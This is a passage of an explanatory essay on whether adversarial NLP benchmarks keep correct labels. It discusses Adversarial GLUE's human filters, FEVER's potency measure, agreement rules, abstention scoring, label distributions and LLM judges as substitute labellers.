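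Kappa also shows how much disagreement remained on SST-2. If the votes are about evenly divided between the two labels, a kappa of 0.52 means that 76% of annotator pairs agree. All pairs agree in a 5–0 vote, and 60% agree in a 4–1 vote, so about 40% of the texts must have had unanimous votes and the other 60% one dissenter.

### What the "around 90%" figure means

According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the adversarial examples were invalid or ambiguous, "either changing the original semantic meanings or misleading human annotators as well". People never saw most of these examples, so the figure does not mean that they rejected nine out of ten attacks.

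The 90% is the share of successful attacks that failed at least one filter. According to the paper, the automatic filters removed around 60–80% of the examples. Of the rest, around 30–40% failed because the workers didn't agree and 20–30% because the label had changed. A table in the appendix gives the exact shares for the five word-level attacks. On average, the automatic filters removed 77–85% of these attacks' successful edits, depending on the task. The last column below is calculated from the others.

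| Task | Removed automatically | Workers didn't agree | Workers chose another label | Kept | Kept, as a share of texts that people saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.6% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 47% |
| MNLI | 80.8% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% | 29% |
| RTE | 77.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 42% |
| QNLI | 82.1% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 30% |
| QQP | 84.7% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 32% |

People therefore rejected between 53% and 71% of the texts they saw, which is still a high rate, but they would also have rejected some unedited texts. Individual workers chose the correct label for 89.2% of unedited SST-2 texts and 80.4% of unedited MNLI texts. If their mistakes were independent, about 9% of the unedited SST-2 texts and 25% of the unedited MNLI texts would have failed the same two checks.

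The automatic filters are weak evidence of validity. An edited review that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still have a clear label, which would make it a valid adversarial example for BERT. On SST-2, people accepted 10% of the successful word-level attacks and rejected 12%. They did not label the other 78%, so it is unknown how many of those they would have accepted.

The texts people saw may also have been worse than average. An edit that reverses a review's sentiment should change the answer of any competent model, so requiring an edit to fool three models probably favours edits that change the correct label. The limit on changed words may have the opposite effect by removing some of the most garbled texts.

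Attacks with filter rates near 90% can also differ in how often people accept their texts. On SST-2, the filters removed 90.6% of TextFooler's successes and 90.0% of TextBugger's, which here consisted of typos. But people accepted only 37% of the TextFooler texts they saw, compared with 78% of the TextBugger texts.

### Items that skipped the human check

Wang and colleagues exempted 1,760 of the 4,978 test items (35%) from the crowdworkers' checks. These were texts with added distractions, and examples that people had written or built from templates. Wang and colleagues considered them valid, either by definition or because people had already checked them in earlier projects.

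Many of the exemptions from human checking are reasonable. Adding a random web address to a question about the population of the Dutch Republic doesn't change the answer. Neither does adding "and true is true" to an NLI hypothesis, though it sounds odd. But the exempt items strongly affect the results because models did poorly on them. DeBERTa, which had the highest average, scored 57% to 75% on the six types of edit that people had checked and 23% to 54% on the five exempt types.

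The human check didn't catch everything either. One of the paper's QQP examples started with the questions "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" and "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?", which have different meanings. The attack changed the first to "You can learn MMA at 24?" The two questions now mean the same thing, but the label is still "not equivalent", so the benchmark counts models that answered "equivalent" as wrong.

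In 2021, DeBERTa averaged 92.7% on ordinary GLUE and 60.9% on Adversarial GLUE, while BERT averaged 85.8% and 33.7%. The researchers selected items that had fooled models based on BERT and RoBERTa, which explains how BERT could score 33% on the adversarial SST-2 items, where guessing would give about 50%. Because of this selection, the scores don't estimate accuracy on typical edited text, and they are too old to show how current models perform.

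An outside audit of the test labels would be difficult because Wang and colleagues published only a development set of 738 items and kept the test set hidden so that developers couldn't train on it. If 5% of the test labels were wrong, a perfect model would score 95%, and small differences between models near that score would mean little.

### Scores that discount incorrect items

Fact-checking researchers tried including the share of correct items in the score. In FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a system reads a claim and decides whether Wikipedia supports it, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. For the first two labels, the system must also find the right evidence. The FEVER score is the share of claims for which the system gets the label and any required evidence right.

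In 2019, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, proposed a measure of an attack's strength called potency. Let $c_a$ be the share of attack $a$'s claims that are correct, meaning that they are grammatical, have the right label and follow the task's rules. Let $f_{s,a}$ be system $s$'s FEVER score on those claims, and $|S|$ the number of systems. Then

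$$\text{potency}(a) = c_a \times \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \left(1 - f_{s,a}\right).$$

The average without $c_a$ is the raw potency. Thorne and colleagues estimated $c_a$ by checking about 100 claims from each attack. The table shows three of their five attacks and, for comparison, unedited claims.

| Claims | Raw potency | Correct | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and machine paraphrase | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |
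| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| Rules learned from a model's errors | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Unedited | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |

The paraphrase attack had the highest raw potency but came last after the discount, below even the unedited claims. It often used synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. The hand-written rules also produced errors, such as turning "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

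Multiplying by $c_a$ assumes that systems fail equally often on correct and incorrect claims. This is doubtful because a good system should disagree with a wrong label. In the paraphrase attack, 66% of the claims were incorrect and systems failed on 65.6%, so every failure could have been on an incorrect claim. In that case, the attack would have exposed no real weakness, but its potency would still be 22%.

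Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, earlier described a version that avoids this problem. It measures the failure rate only on claims that pass the human check, then multiplies that rate by the share of claims that pass. This gives the share of all submitted claims that are correct and also cause a failure. Someone must check every claim, whereas the later version needs only a sample to be checked.

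Both versions of potency discount claims for reasons other than a wrong label. Under FEVER's rules, a claim with a deliberate typo counts as incorrect even if everyone can understand it. Potency therefore can't show whether typo attacks preserve labels better or worse than paraphrases do.

The discount for incorrect claims changed the result of a competition in which teams attacked each other's systems. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) reports a potency of 66.8% for the winning team, TMLab, with 84.8% of its claims correct. Dividing the potency by the correctness rate gives a raw potency of 78.8%. The team NbAuzDrLqg had a slightly higher raw potency, 79.6%, but came third because only 64.7% of its claims were correct. Its attacks included vague and hedged statements, and some of its attack types broke the task's rules.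 The 2025 survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* still lists correctness rates and adjusted potency among its measures.

The matching score for systems is called resilience. It averages a system's FEVER scores over all the attacks and gives more weight to attacks with more correct claims:

$$\text{resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_a c_a f_{s,a}}{\sum_a c_a}.$$

The weights made little difference in the study of six systems. An unweighted average gives the same ranking, and no system's score changes by more than 1.5 points. The weights reduce the influence of a bad attack as a whole, but they don't correct its labels. If a paraphrase changes a claim from true to false, a system that labels the paraphrase false still loses credit.

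Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. Papelo's system came seventh of eight in the competition on ordinary claims but first on resilience. In the earlier study, the same system had mostly answered "not enough information" on claims edited by the hand-written rules. That label requires no evidence, so the system got full credit whenever the label was correct. This tendency may partly explain its high resilience.

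## Repairs that keep human judges: agreement filters, an "unclear" option and label distributions

Potency discounts a whole attack, but benchmark creators can also handle its bad items individually. They can drop texts that readers disagree on, let readers and models answer "unclear", or score a model against the distribution of readers' answers. They can also use only tasks where a calculation can confirm the answer.

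The edit from "The acting is good" to "The acting is tolerable" shows how the repairs differ. In the invented chain of reviews, 92% of readers called the "good" version positive, and 60% called the "tolerable" version positive.

### Agreement filters

An agreement filter keeps an edited text only if enough annotators give it the same label. Adversarial GLUE required four out of five, and the label also had to match the original. If a share $p$ of all readers would choose the original label, the text passes with probability

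$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

This is 92% for a text with 90% support and 34% for a text with 60% support. "The acting is tolerable" therefore has about a one-in-three chance of entering the test as a positive review. Other rules give different results:

| Support for the original label | Four of five | Five of five | Eight of ten | Sixteen of twenty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% pass | 59% | 93% | 96% |
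| 60% | 34% | 8% | 17% | 5% |
| 50% | 19% | 3% | 5% | under 1% |

Requiring all five readers to agree removes most borderline texts, but also 41% of the clear ones. Larger panels with the same 80% agreement requirement remove more borderline texts and fewer clear ones, but cost two or four times as much.

The filter's output also depends on its input. Suppose an attack produces 600 texts with 90% support and 400 borderline texts with 60%. About 551 of the first group and 135 of the second would pass the four-of-five rule, so borderline texts would make up 20% of the test, down from 40%. Under an eight-of-ten rule, they would make up 11%.

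In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write the test items. Each writer received a passage and a target label, and tried to write a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model would mislabel. If the model did mislabel it, two other people labelled the passage and hypothesis. The pair passed if both agreed with the writer. If only one did, a third person broke the tie.

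This amounts to a majority of three, a more lenient rule than four of five. A pair with support $p$ passes with probability $p^2(3-2p)$, which is 97% at 90% support and 65% at 60%. Even so, verification almost halved the models' apparent error rate. The models disagreed with the writers on 18.54% of the pairs, but the verifiers confirmed a model error on only 9.52%.

In one pair that passed, the passage defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The hypothesis was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The writer intended a contradiction, and two of the three verifiers agreed, while the other voted neutral. The dissenter may have reasoned that the passage doesn't say what melee weapons are bad at.

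Fleiss' kappa on the development and test pairs was between 0.68 and 0.72, about the same as for SNLI. As with Adversarial GLUE, the filter probably raised the figure. The procedure was also slow, averaging 283 seconds per verified pair.

In *DynaSent*, Potts, Geiger and colleagues (2020) had five people label each sentence as positive, negative, mixed or without sentiment. For the test set, at least four had to agree, and sentences that most people called mixed were left out. "Probably a little pricey for lunch" got four votes for negative and one for mixed, so it would pass. "This concept is really cool in name only" would fail because it got three votes for negative, one for mixed and one for no sentiment, although a careful reader would probably recognise it as a complaint. The filter can therefore remove sentences that are hard to read but have a clear label.

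The first round of DynaSent used sentences from Yelp reviews. In the second, people tried to fool a sentiment model, mostly by editing a review sentence. The share of sentences with a "mixed" majority or no majority rose from 14% to 27%. Potts and colleagues attribute part of the increase to workers' common tactic of writing sentences with mixed sentiment, a label the model couldn't give. Attackers who can choose their edits freely may therefore produce many borderline texts simply because the model has no suitable label for them.

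In the bird-or-bicycle contest, Brown and colleagues worded the question to make their agreement rule stricter. At least three people judged each image, which was accepted only if all of them answered "definitely yes" for one object and "definitely no" for the other. "Definitely yes" included the words "I am confident that no other tasker will guess 'no'". With a simple vote, three readers would unanimously call "The acting is tolerable" positive 22% of the time. Under the contest's wording, a reader who considers it positive but expects others to disagree could not truthfully answer "definitely yes".

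Agreement filters are still in use. For *DecisionRobust* (2026), a robustness benchmark for decision models, two language models answer each edited text without seeing the reference answer, and both must match it. People then decide on every remaining text edit. Running the models first saves labour, but people never see a clear item that either model gets wrong. A planned fuller release would include the candidates removed after the models' check.

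### Should a test leave out the cases that divide readers?

One objection to filtering is that it removes inputs that real systems have to handle. A moderation system must decide what to do with a comment that half its readers find abusive, and people who want to evade the system may write such comments on purpose. A test that leaves these comments out may give a good score to a system that handles them badly.

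In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) defend the opposite priority, arguing that test labels should be reliably correct. Collecting several labels per item catches most careless mistakes, and pilot studies catch most unclear guidelines, but legitimate disagreement remains. For example, most American English speakers would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl say the simplest solution is to find and discard such items.

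They also point out a problem with keeping them under a single label. A model can learn from the training data which answer annotators usually give, while a person taking the test gives their own opinion. The model may then outscore every individual without understanding the sentences any better.

A benchmark can discard ambiguous items and still test how models handle ambiguity. Bowman and Dahl suggest multiple-choice questions in which one answer is debatable and all the others are plainly wrong, so that a sound model should pick the debatable one. A benchmark can also accept any answer that trustworthy annotators support. For the NLI pair about "more interesting seminars", entailment and neutral would both count as correct, and contradiction would still be an error. Accepting several answers doesn't help with a borderline review if the only labels are "positive" and "negative", because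 both would count as correct and the model couldn't be wrong.

Bowman and Dahl are right that a tester needs a defensible answer before counting an error. But a filtered score applies only to clear texts, so a developer shouldn't use it to predict how a moderation system will handle disputed comments. Testers could at least show how much the filter leaves out by publishing the number of texts removed and the votes on them. Potts and colleagues released all their annotators' responses, so anyone can apply a different filtering rule.

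### An "unclear" option

A tester can keep borderline texts by letting annotators mark them as unclear and letting the model abstain. Suppose that when ten readers must choose between positive and negative, six call "The acting is tolerable" positive and four call it negative. With a third option, four might say positive, two negative and four unclear. The tester would record the text as unclear and no longer expect the model to call it positive.

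The instructions need to say what the "unclear" option means. Older sentiment datasets often have a "neutral" category in the middle of a rating scale, and Potts and colleagues suspected that it mixed several kinds of text. They had five people relabel the development set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. Of the 229 "neutral" sentences, only 44 got a majority for "no sentiment". The others got a majority for positive (64), negative (57) or mixed (39), or had no majority (25).

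Some of the 872 unedited sentences with positive or negative labels were also unclear. About 12% were judged mixed or had no majority label, and another 4% got a different label. A test that offers an "unclear" option therefore needs to offer it for the originals too. Otherwise, researchers will blame the edits for doubts that readers already had.

Once a model can abstain, the tester has to decide how to score abstentions. Suppose a panel finds 70 of 100 edited reviews clear and 30 unclear. One model always answers, and gets 60 of the clear reviews right and 10 wrong. A more cautious model gets 57 of the clear reviews right and 3 wrong, and abstains on the other 10. It also abstains on 25 of the 30 unclear reviews.

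| Measure | Always answers | Sometimes abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on clear reviews | 60 of 70 (86%) | 57 of 70 (81%) |
| Wrong answers on clear reviews | 10 | 3 |
| Right overall, if abstaining is right on unclear reviews | 60 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

The first measure favours the model that always answers, and the other two favour the cautious one. A tester can combine right and wrong answers by giving one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and $-k$ for a wrong one. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns it more than abstaining on average when

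$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

With a penalty of 1, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3, when it is above 75%. With $k = 3$, the two models score 30 and 48 points on the clear reviews. The penalty should depend on the use. A wrong answer from a film recommendation system does little harm, while wrongly deleting a comment may do more harm than sending it to a moderator.

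Brown and colleagues let models abstain on any adversarial image and counted a mistake only if the model named the wrong object. To stop models from abstaining on everything, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images.

This rule is suitable if the main aim is to avoid confident errors, but under it no attack could succeed against a model that recognises edited inputs and always abstains on them. A spam filter that did this would send every misspelt advertisement to a person. A text benchmark should therefore also report how often an edit makes the model abstain on a text that readers still find clear. If "amateurish" becomes "amateirish" and the model abstains, the attack has stopped the model from classifying a readable text, even though it hasn't caused a wrong answer.

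An "unclear" option is easy to add to a survey, but it doesn't identify texts on which confident readers disagree, and annotators in a hurry can choose it to avoid thinking. Ordinary classifiers also have no "unclear" output, so someone has to choose a confidence level below which the classifiers abstain, and the comparison between models depends on that choice.

### Scoring against the readers' split

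A label distribution keeps the whole vote. The tester asks one panel about the original text and another about the edited version, then compares the model's probabilities with each panel's answers. A common measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the panel's shares are $p$, the model's probabilities are $q$ and their average is $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$, then

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

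The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which the ChaosNLI figures use.

Suppose two models both give "The acting is good" a 95% probability of being positive. In the human panel, 92% label it positive, so each model's divergence from the panel is only 0.003. When "good" is changed to "tolerable", the panel's positive share falls to 60%. The first model's probability drops to 45%, while the second's stays at 95%.

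For the first model, $p = (0.60, 0.40)$, $q = (0.45, 0.55)$ and $m = (0.525, 0.475)$. The first sum in the formula is 0.0164 and the second is 0.0163, so the divergence is about 0.016.

| | Panel | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" before the edit | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| "Positive" after the edit | 60% | 45% | 95% |
| Result with the copied label | | wrong | right |
| Divergence from the panel after the edit | | 0.016 | 0.141 |

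With a copied label, the attack succeeds against the first model and fails against the second. The first model scores much better against the panel because it responded to the praise becoming fainter. It dropped by 50 points while readers dropped by 32, so its score includes a small penalty.

### How many readers a distribution needs

Five readers are too few to measure how labels split. If $n$ readers label each version, the standard error of the panel's 32-point drop is about $56/\sqrt{n}$ points. That is 25 points with five readers, 18 with ten and 6 with a hundred.

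Small panels also make good models look worse. A model that gave "tolerable" exactly 60% would have a true divergence of 0, but its measured divergence from five randomly chosen readers would average about 0.048, three times the true divergence of the first model in the table. With ten readers the average is 0.020, and with a hundred about 0.002. Testing more reviews doesn't remove this error, because divergence can't be negative and so the errors don't cancel out.

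*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons between two models to find when a difference becomes statistically significant. When the measure was mean absolute error, even a test of 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item. Adding raters helped more than adding items for this measure, but adding items helped more when the researchers counted how often one model beat the other. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) studies the same problem for training data by drawing panels of 3 to 100 people from 100 annotators per item.

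Bowman and Dahl estimate that labelling an NLI pair takes at least 45 seconds, which costs about 19 cents at their assumed pay of \$15 an hour. At that rate, collecting five labels each for 1,000 original and 1,000 edited pairs would cost about \$1,900, and collecting a hundred each would cost about \$37,500. This kind of scoring therefore suits a fixed test set better than an attack in progress.

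Label distributions also vary between groups of human annotators, so some divergence between models and humans is expected. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) measured the divergence between model and human labels for political speech. On the detailed labels, the combined models had a divergence of 0.39 from the human annotators. This is close to the average divergence of 0.35 between the human annotators themselves when they were split into two groups.

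### A share of readers as a degree of truth

When 60% of judges label a review positive, the split may come from mixed sentiment, different readings or mistakes, so the share doesn't measure how positive the review is. If 20% of hurried readers misread "No one will dislike this film" as negative, scoring against their labels gives a perfect score to a model that predicts positive with 80% probability and penalizes one that correctly predicts it with 100%.

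*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) takes the opposite position, arguing that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity in the concept, so the distribution of their answers is the correct training target. Persistence matters because some disagreement comes from error. When annotators in VariErr NLI rechecked their reasons, they no longer stood by about 15% of their labels, so a raw vote includes some errors that annotators would withdraw. A distribution of rechecked answers would be a better target, though it would cost even more to collect.

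*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) raises a different objection, that measures of this kind show whether a model matches people's answers, not whether it makes good decisions. The study instead penalizes errors more heavily when annotators agree more. In a simple version, the penalty would be the gap between the two labels' shares, so a wrong answer would carry a penalty of 0.84 on "good" and 0.20 on "tolerable". This keeps borderline texts in the test without letting them dominate the score, but it still treats the majority label as the right one.

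A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no attack study that collects a panel's label distribution before and after each edit and scores models against both. Some related studies use parts of this method. In *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) adjust a model so that its answers to a question match the distribution of human answers, and check that it doesn't apply the same distribution to similar questions that people answer differently. They found that questions with similar internal representations in a model could have very different human answers. Similarity thresholds in attacks have the same weakness, because an edited text can be close enough to the original to pass the threshold even when people would label the two differently.

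*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses people as the standard for stability. Ten annotators rated answers under differently worded versions of the same instructions, and the study sets their kappa of 0.80 as the level a model should reach. It reworded the instructions rather than the texts, and used kappa instead of label distributions.

Another option is to ask annotators directly how much an edit should matter, which needs only one judgement per edit instead of two panels. In *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026), annotators grade how far an edit shifts support from the original answer to another one. A model should change its answer after a strong edit but not after a weak one. However, annotators have to compare the two versions, which may make a gradual change look harmless, as in the sorites series.

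### Tasks where a program can check the answer

Mathematics avoids much of this because a correct answer doesn't depend on a vote. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models, which score the steps of a worked solution and help train other models. They edited solutions in three ways: adding redundant restatements (step inflation), reordering steps that don't depend on each other (position edits), and adding words such as "clearly" (confidence edits).

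For example, a solution may say that Ana had 12 apples, gave away 5 and has $12 - 5 = 7$ left. Step inflation could add "So 5 of the 12 apples are gone, which leaves 7." A computer algebra program can confirm that the answer is still 7, and it can also match answers written differently, such as ½ and 0.5. If the score rises, it can't be because the solution became more correct.

When a model scores a solution by averaging its step scores, padding raises the score if the added steps score above the average of the others. For example, a solution with two steps scored 0.6 and 0.8 gets 0.70, and adding a restatement that scores 0.9 raises the average to 0.77. Step inflation raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's scores by more than 10% on 47.6% of the solutions.

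Shihab and colleagues still had people check the edits. Three graduate researchers, who didn't know which edit they were looking at, judged 500 edited solutions:

| Edit | Final answer preserved | Reasoning still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Step inflation | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Position | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 98.9% |

These rates are far higher than those for sentiment attacks, and the annotators agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.82). But the two columns differ, most of all for position edits. A model that scores individual steps should lower its score when reordering has broken the reasoning, even if the final answer is still 7. Whether a solution counts as "correct" therefore depends on whether the label describes the answer or the reasoning. Shihab and colleagues removed the faulty solutions they found, but because people checked only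 a sample, others probably remain.

They also tried to detect the edits by abstaining on unusual scores. This caught almost none, because the edited solutions scored within the normal range. Abstention depends on detecting when a model is unsure, and the model's own score may not show this.

The algebra program can check whether an answer is correct, but it can't detect an ambiguous question. The edits in *EST-PRM* change only the solution, so the correct answer to the problem stays the same. If an edit changed the problem from "Ana gives away 5 apples" to "Ana shares 5 apples with Ben", readers might disagree about whether she keeps some of the five. The program would still compare every answer with 7. When edits affect the question, someone has to read it, as Romanou and colleagues had their experts do.

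Formal proof checking has a similar limit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tests models that translate ordinary mathematical proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify them. A script confirmed that each of 2,637 small edits changed only one continuous piece of text, and people inspected 100 pairs of original and reworded inputs. Lean can confirm that a translated proof is valid, but not that it proves the original theorem. The study used a judge model to check whether translations matched the original text, and manual checks agreed with the model on 94% of sampled verdicts about statements and 90% of those about proofs.

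Tests of this kind are good for checking whether padding or rewording misleads a model. They don't measure how a model responds when the wording itself determines the label, as when "good" becomes "tolerable" in a review or an insult becomes milder in a comment. To find out how a moderation system handles such edits, a developer still needs people to read them.

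## Language models as substitute labellers

A panel of readers can decide whether "The acting is tolerable" is still a positive review, but an attack can produce thousands of such sentences, and few research teams can pay people to read them all. Many evaluators now use a large language model instead, called an LLM judge. It may label the edited text or compare it with the original to check whether the meaning has changed. LLM judges checked the edits in *Brittlebench* and in Tran's catalogue.

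Researchers usually test a language model judge by counting how often its answers match people's. Most texts are easy, and almost any judge gets them right. But the judge is needed to find the texts for which the label copied from the original text is wrong or disputed, so it succeeds only if it matches a human panel on those.

### How a judge can agree 95% of the time and miss most bad labels

Suppose readers check 1,000 edited texts and reject the copied label on 50 of them.

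| | Readers accept the label | Readers reject the label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 940 | 40 | 980 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the readers on 950 of 1,000 texts, or 95%, but misses 40 of the 50 bad labels. A program that accepted every label would also score 95%.

Recall, the share of bad labels that the judge finds, is 20% here. Precision, the share of its rejections that readers agree with, is 50%. The F1 score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.29. Cohen's kappa is 0.26, compared with 0 for the program that accepts everything, so kappa exposes poor judging more clearly than raw agreement does.

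Agreement also depends on how many bad labels the set contains. If half the labels were bad and the judge made each kind of mistake at the same rate as before, it would agree with readers only 59% of the time. An agreement rate measured on ordinary text therefore doesn't apply to successful attacks, which contain far more changed labels.

### Sentence pairs that divide native speakers

The same pattern appears in real data. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) studied benchmarks that pair an acceptable sentence with a slightly different one that should sound wrong. In the English benchmark, BLiMP, about 20 crowdworkers had judged each of 348 pairs. On 19 pairs (5.5%), at most half of the workers preferred the intended sentence.

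Tang and Qu gave the same choice to Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna, and treated the three models as a panel that decides by majority. They also drew panels of one, three and five crowdworkers, and scored every panel against the remaining workers.

| Who checked the pairs | Agreement with the other readers | Unsupported pairs found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 0.24 |
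| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 0.33 |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 0.37 |
| LLM panel | 94.9% | 11% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, rating each sentence separately | 90.1% | 39% | 0.25 |

The LLM panel had the highest agreement in the table and the lowest recall. It flagged six pairs (1.7%), and only two of those were among the 19 that readers didn't support.

Most of the 19 pairs probably divided readers about evenly. If readers had clearly rejected a label, a larger panel would have caught it more often, but human recall didn't rise with panel size. One pair, "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from", split the crowdworkers 50–50. A single person flags such a pair half the time because people differ. The three models all chose the intended sentence, so their agreement is little evidence of whether people would agree.

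When asked in other ways, the models found more of the unsupported pairs but raised more false alarms. Tang and Qu also showed the models the intended label and asked whether most native speakers would accept it. With this question, Gemini's recall rose from 9% to 40%, while its agreement with readers fell from 95.3% to 89.1%. Its F1 was 0.24, about the same as one person's.

These comparisons are imprecise because they include only 19 unsupported pairs. The best model check had an F1 0.08 lower than that of three people, with a 95% interval from 0.30 lower to 0.15 higher. The gap was smaller on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, 112 of them unsupported. The LLM panel found 39% of those unsupported pairs and had an F1 of 0.37, compared with 0.41 for three people.

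### When the judge and the tested model make the same mistakes

A judge's mistakes would do less harm if they fell on random items. To test whether they do, Tang and Qu ran ten open language models on the English and French pairs. Among pairs whose intended label most people supported, the models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those that Gemini's ratings flagged than on the rest.

The sentences in one French pair were identical except that one used "copinages" and the other used the loanword "plugs". Among native speakers, 92% preferred "copinages", but eight of the ten tested models preferred "plugs". Six of the seven model checks flagged the pair, so a benchmark designer who trusted them would delete a valid item that most of the tested models get wrong.

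Removing all the pairs that Gemini's ratings flagged raised the models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than removing the same number of random pairs, but hardly changed the models' ranking. Tang and Qu fixed their method in advance and repeated the test on Dutch pairs, where accuracy was 13.4 points lower on the flagged pairs. They suggest that this happens because judges and tested models learn from similar text, though their data can't confirm the cause. The largest model they tested had only 9 billion parameters.

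These are grammar tests, but the same thing could happen with an attack. If an edit leaves a review negative but both the tested model and the judge classify it as positive, the evaluator will conclude that the label changed and discard a valid adversarial example. This makes the model look more robust than it is. *DecisionRobust* is open to this problem because it had models screen its items before people did.

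### Small changes that judges overlook

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether judges keep their verdict when an edit is harmless and change it when the edit matters, as they should. The judges graded whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Harmless edits changed the format, tone or word order. The other edits widened the claim, for example from "this basin" to "all basins", or made it more certain, such as by deleting "may".

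The researchers turned each judge's grades into verdicts using a cut-off that kept at least 90% of verdicts the same after harmless edits. The table's last column gives regrade agreement, a measure of how consistently a judge repeats its own grades.

| Judge | Verdict kept after harmless edits | Verdict changed when the claim changed | Regrade agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% | 0.41 |
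| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.6% | 44.7% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 40.8% | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 30.9% | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 24.5% | 0.68 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 16.8% | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% | 0.97 |
| Average | 94.5% | 31.9% | |

A judge that always gave the same verdict would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. Llama 4 Scout comes close to this, so it would have ranked among the best in a study that tested only harmless edits.

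The judges detected edits that widened a claim more often (38.3%) than edits that made it more certain (26.2%). They did worst when a hedge such as "may" was deleted, which changed the verdict only 21.0% of the time. This is a concern for sentiment tests, where a swap such as "good" to "tolerable" also changes the degree of a statement and not its subject. But the study did not test sentiment judgements, and most of its seven judges are small, cheap models, so larger ones may do better.

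### Edited texts that people couldn't label

An early study of LLM judges on adversarial text shows that the results of comparing them with a human depend heavily on the choice of items. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to relabel the output of five attacks. To check GPT-4's labels, one of the researchers labelled 100 edited texts for each of four combinations of dataset and attack. The datasets were MNLI and AG News, a collection of news articles labelled by topic.

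The researcher found many texts impossible to label, either because they made no sense or because two labels seemed equally good. Gupta and colleagues excluded these texts and calculated agreement on the rest. The last column of the table includes them in the total.

| Dataset and attack | Texts the person couldn't label | GPT-4 agreed, of texts the person labelled | GPT-4 agreed, of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
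| MNLI, TextFooler | 35% | 80.0% | 52% |
| MNLI, DeepWordBug | 17% | 84.3% | 70% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 12% | 98.9% | 87% |
| AG News, DeepWordBug | 4% | 95.8% | 92% |

GPT-4 and the human annotator gave the same label to only about half of the MNLI pairs edited by TextFooler. Most of the other pairs had no human label, so GPT-4 can't be counted as wrong on them. But an evaluator who accepts a GPT-4 label for every pair will score the unlabelable ones as if their labels were clear.

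Three of the five attacks changed the correct label of about 40% of the MNLI pairs, according to GPT-4's labels. Some of that may be noise, because even among the labelable TextFooler pairs, GPT-4's label differed from the person's a fifth of the time. Having GPT-4 also label the unedited pairs would show how much to subtract from the 40%.

The study's revised success rates are much lower than the conventional ones. On MNLI, TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. Only part of this drop comes from GPT-4's labels, because Gupta and colleagues also counted an attack as a failure if it was detected by a separate program, which they had trained on TextFooler's output.

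### A bad judge or an undecidable text

When a language model and a human labeller disagree, the model may have mislabelled a clear text, or the text may have no single correct label. Some researchers try to distinguish these cases by checking whether two people agree with each other more often than they agree with the model.

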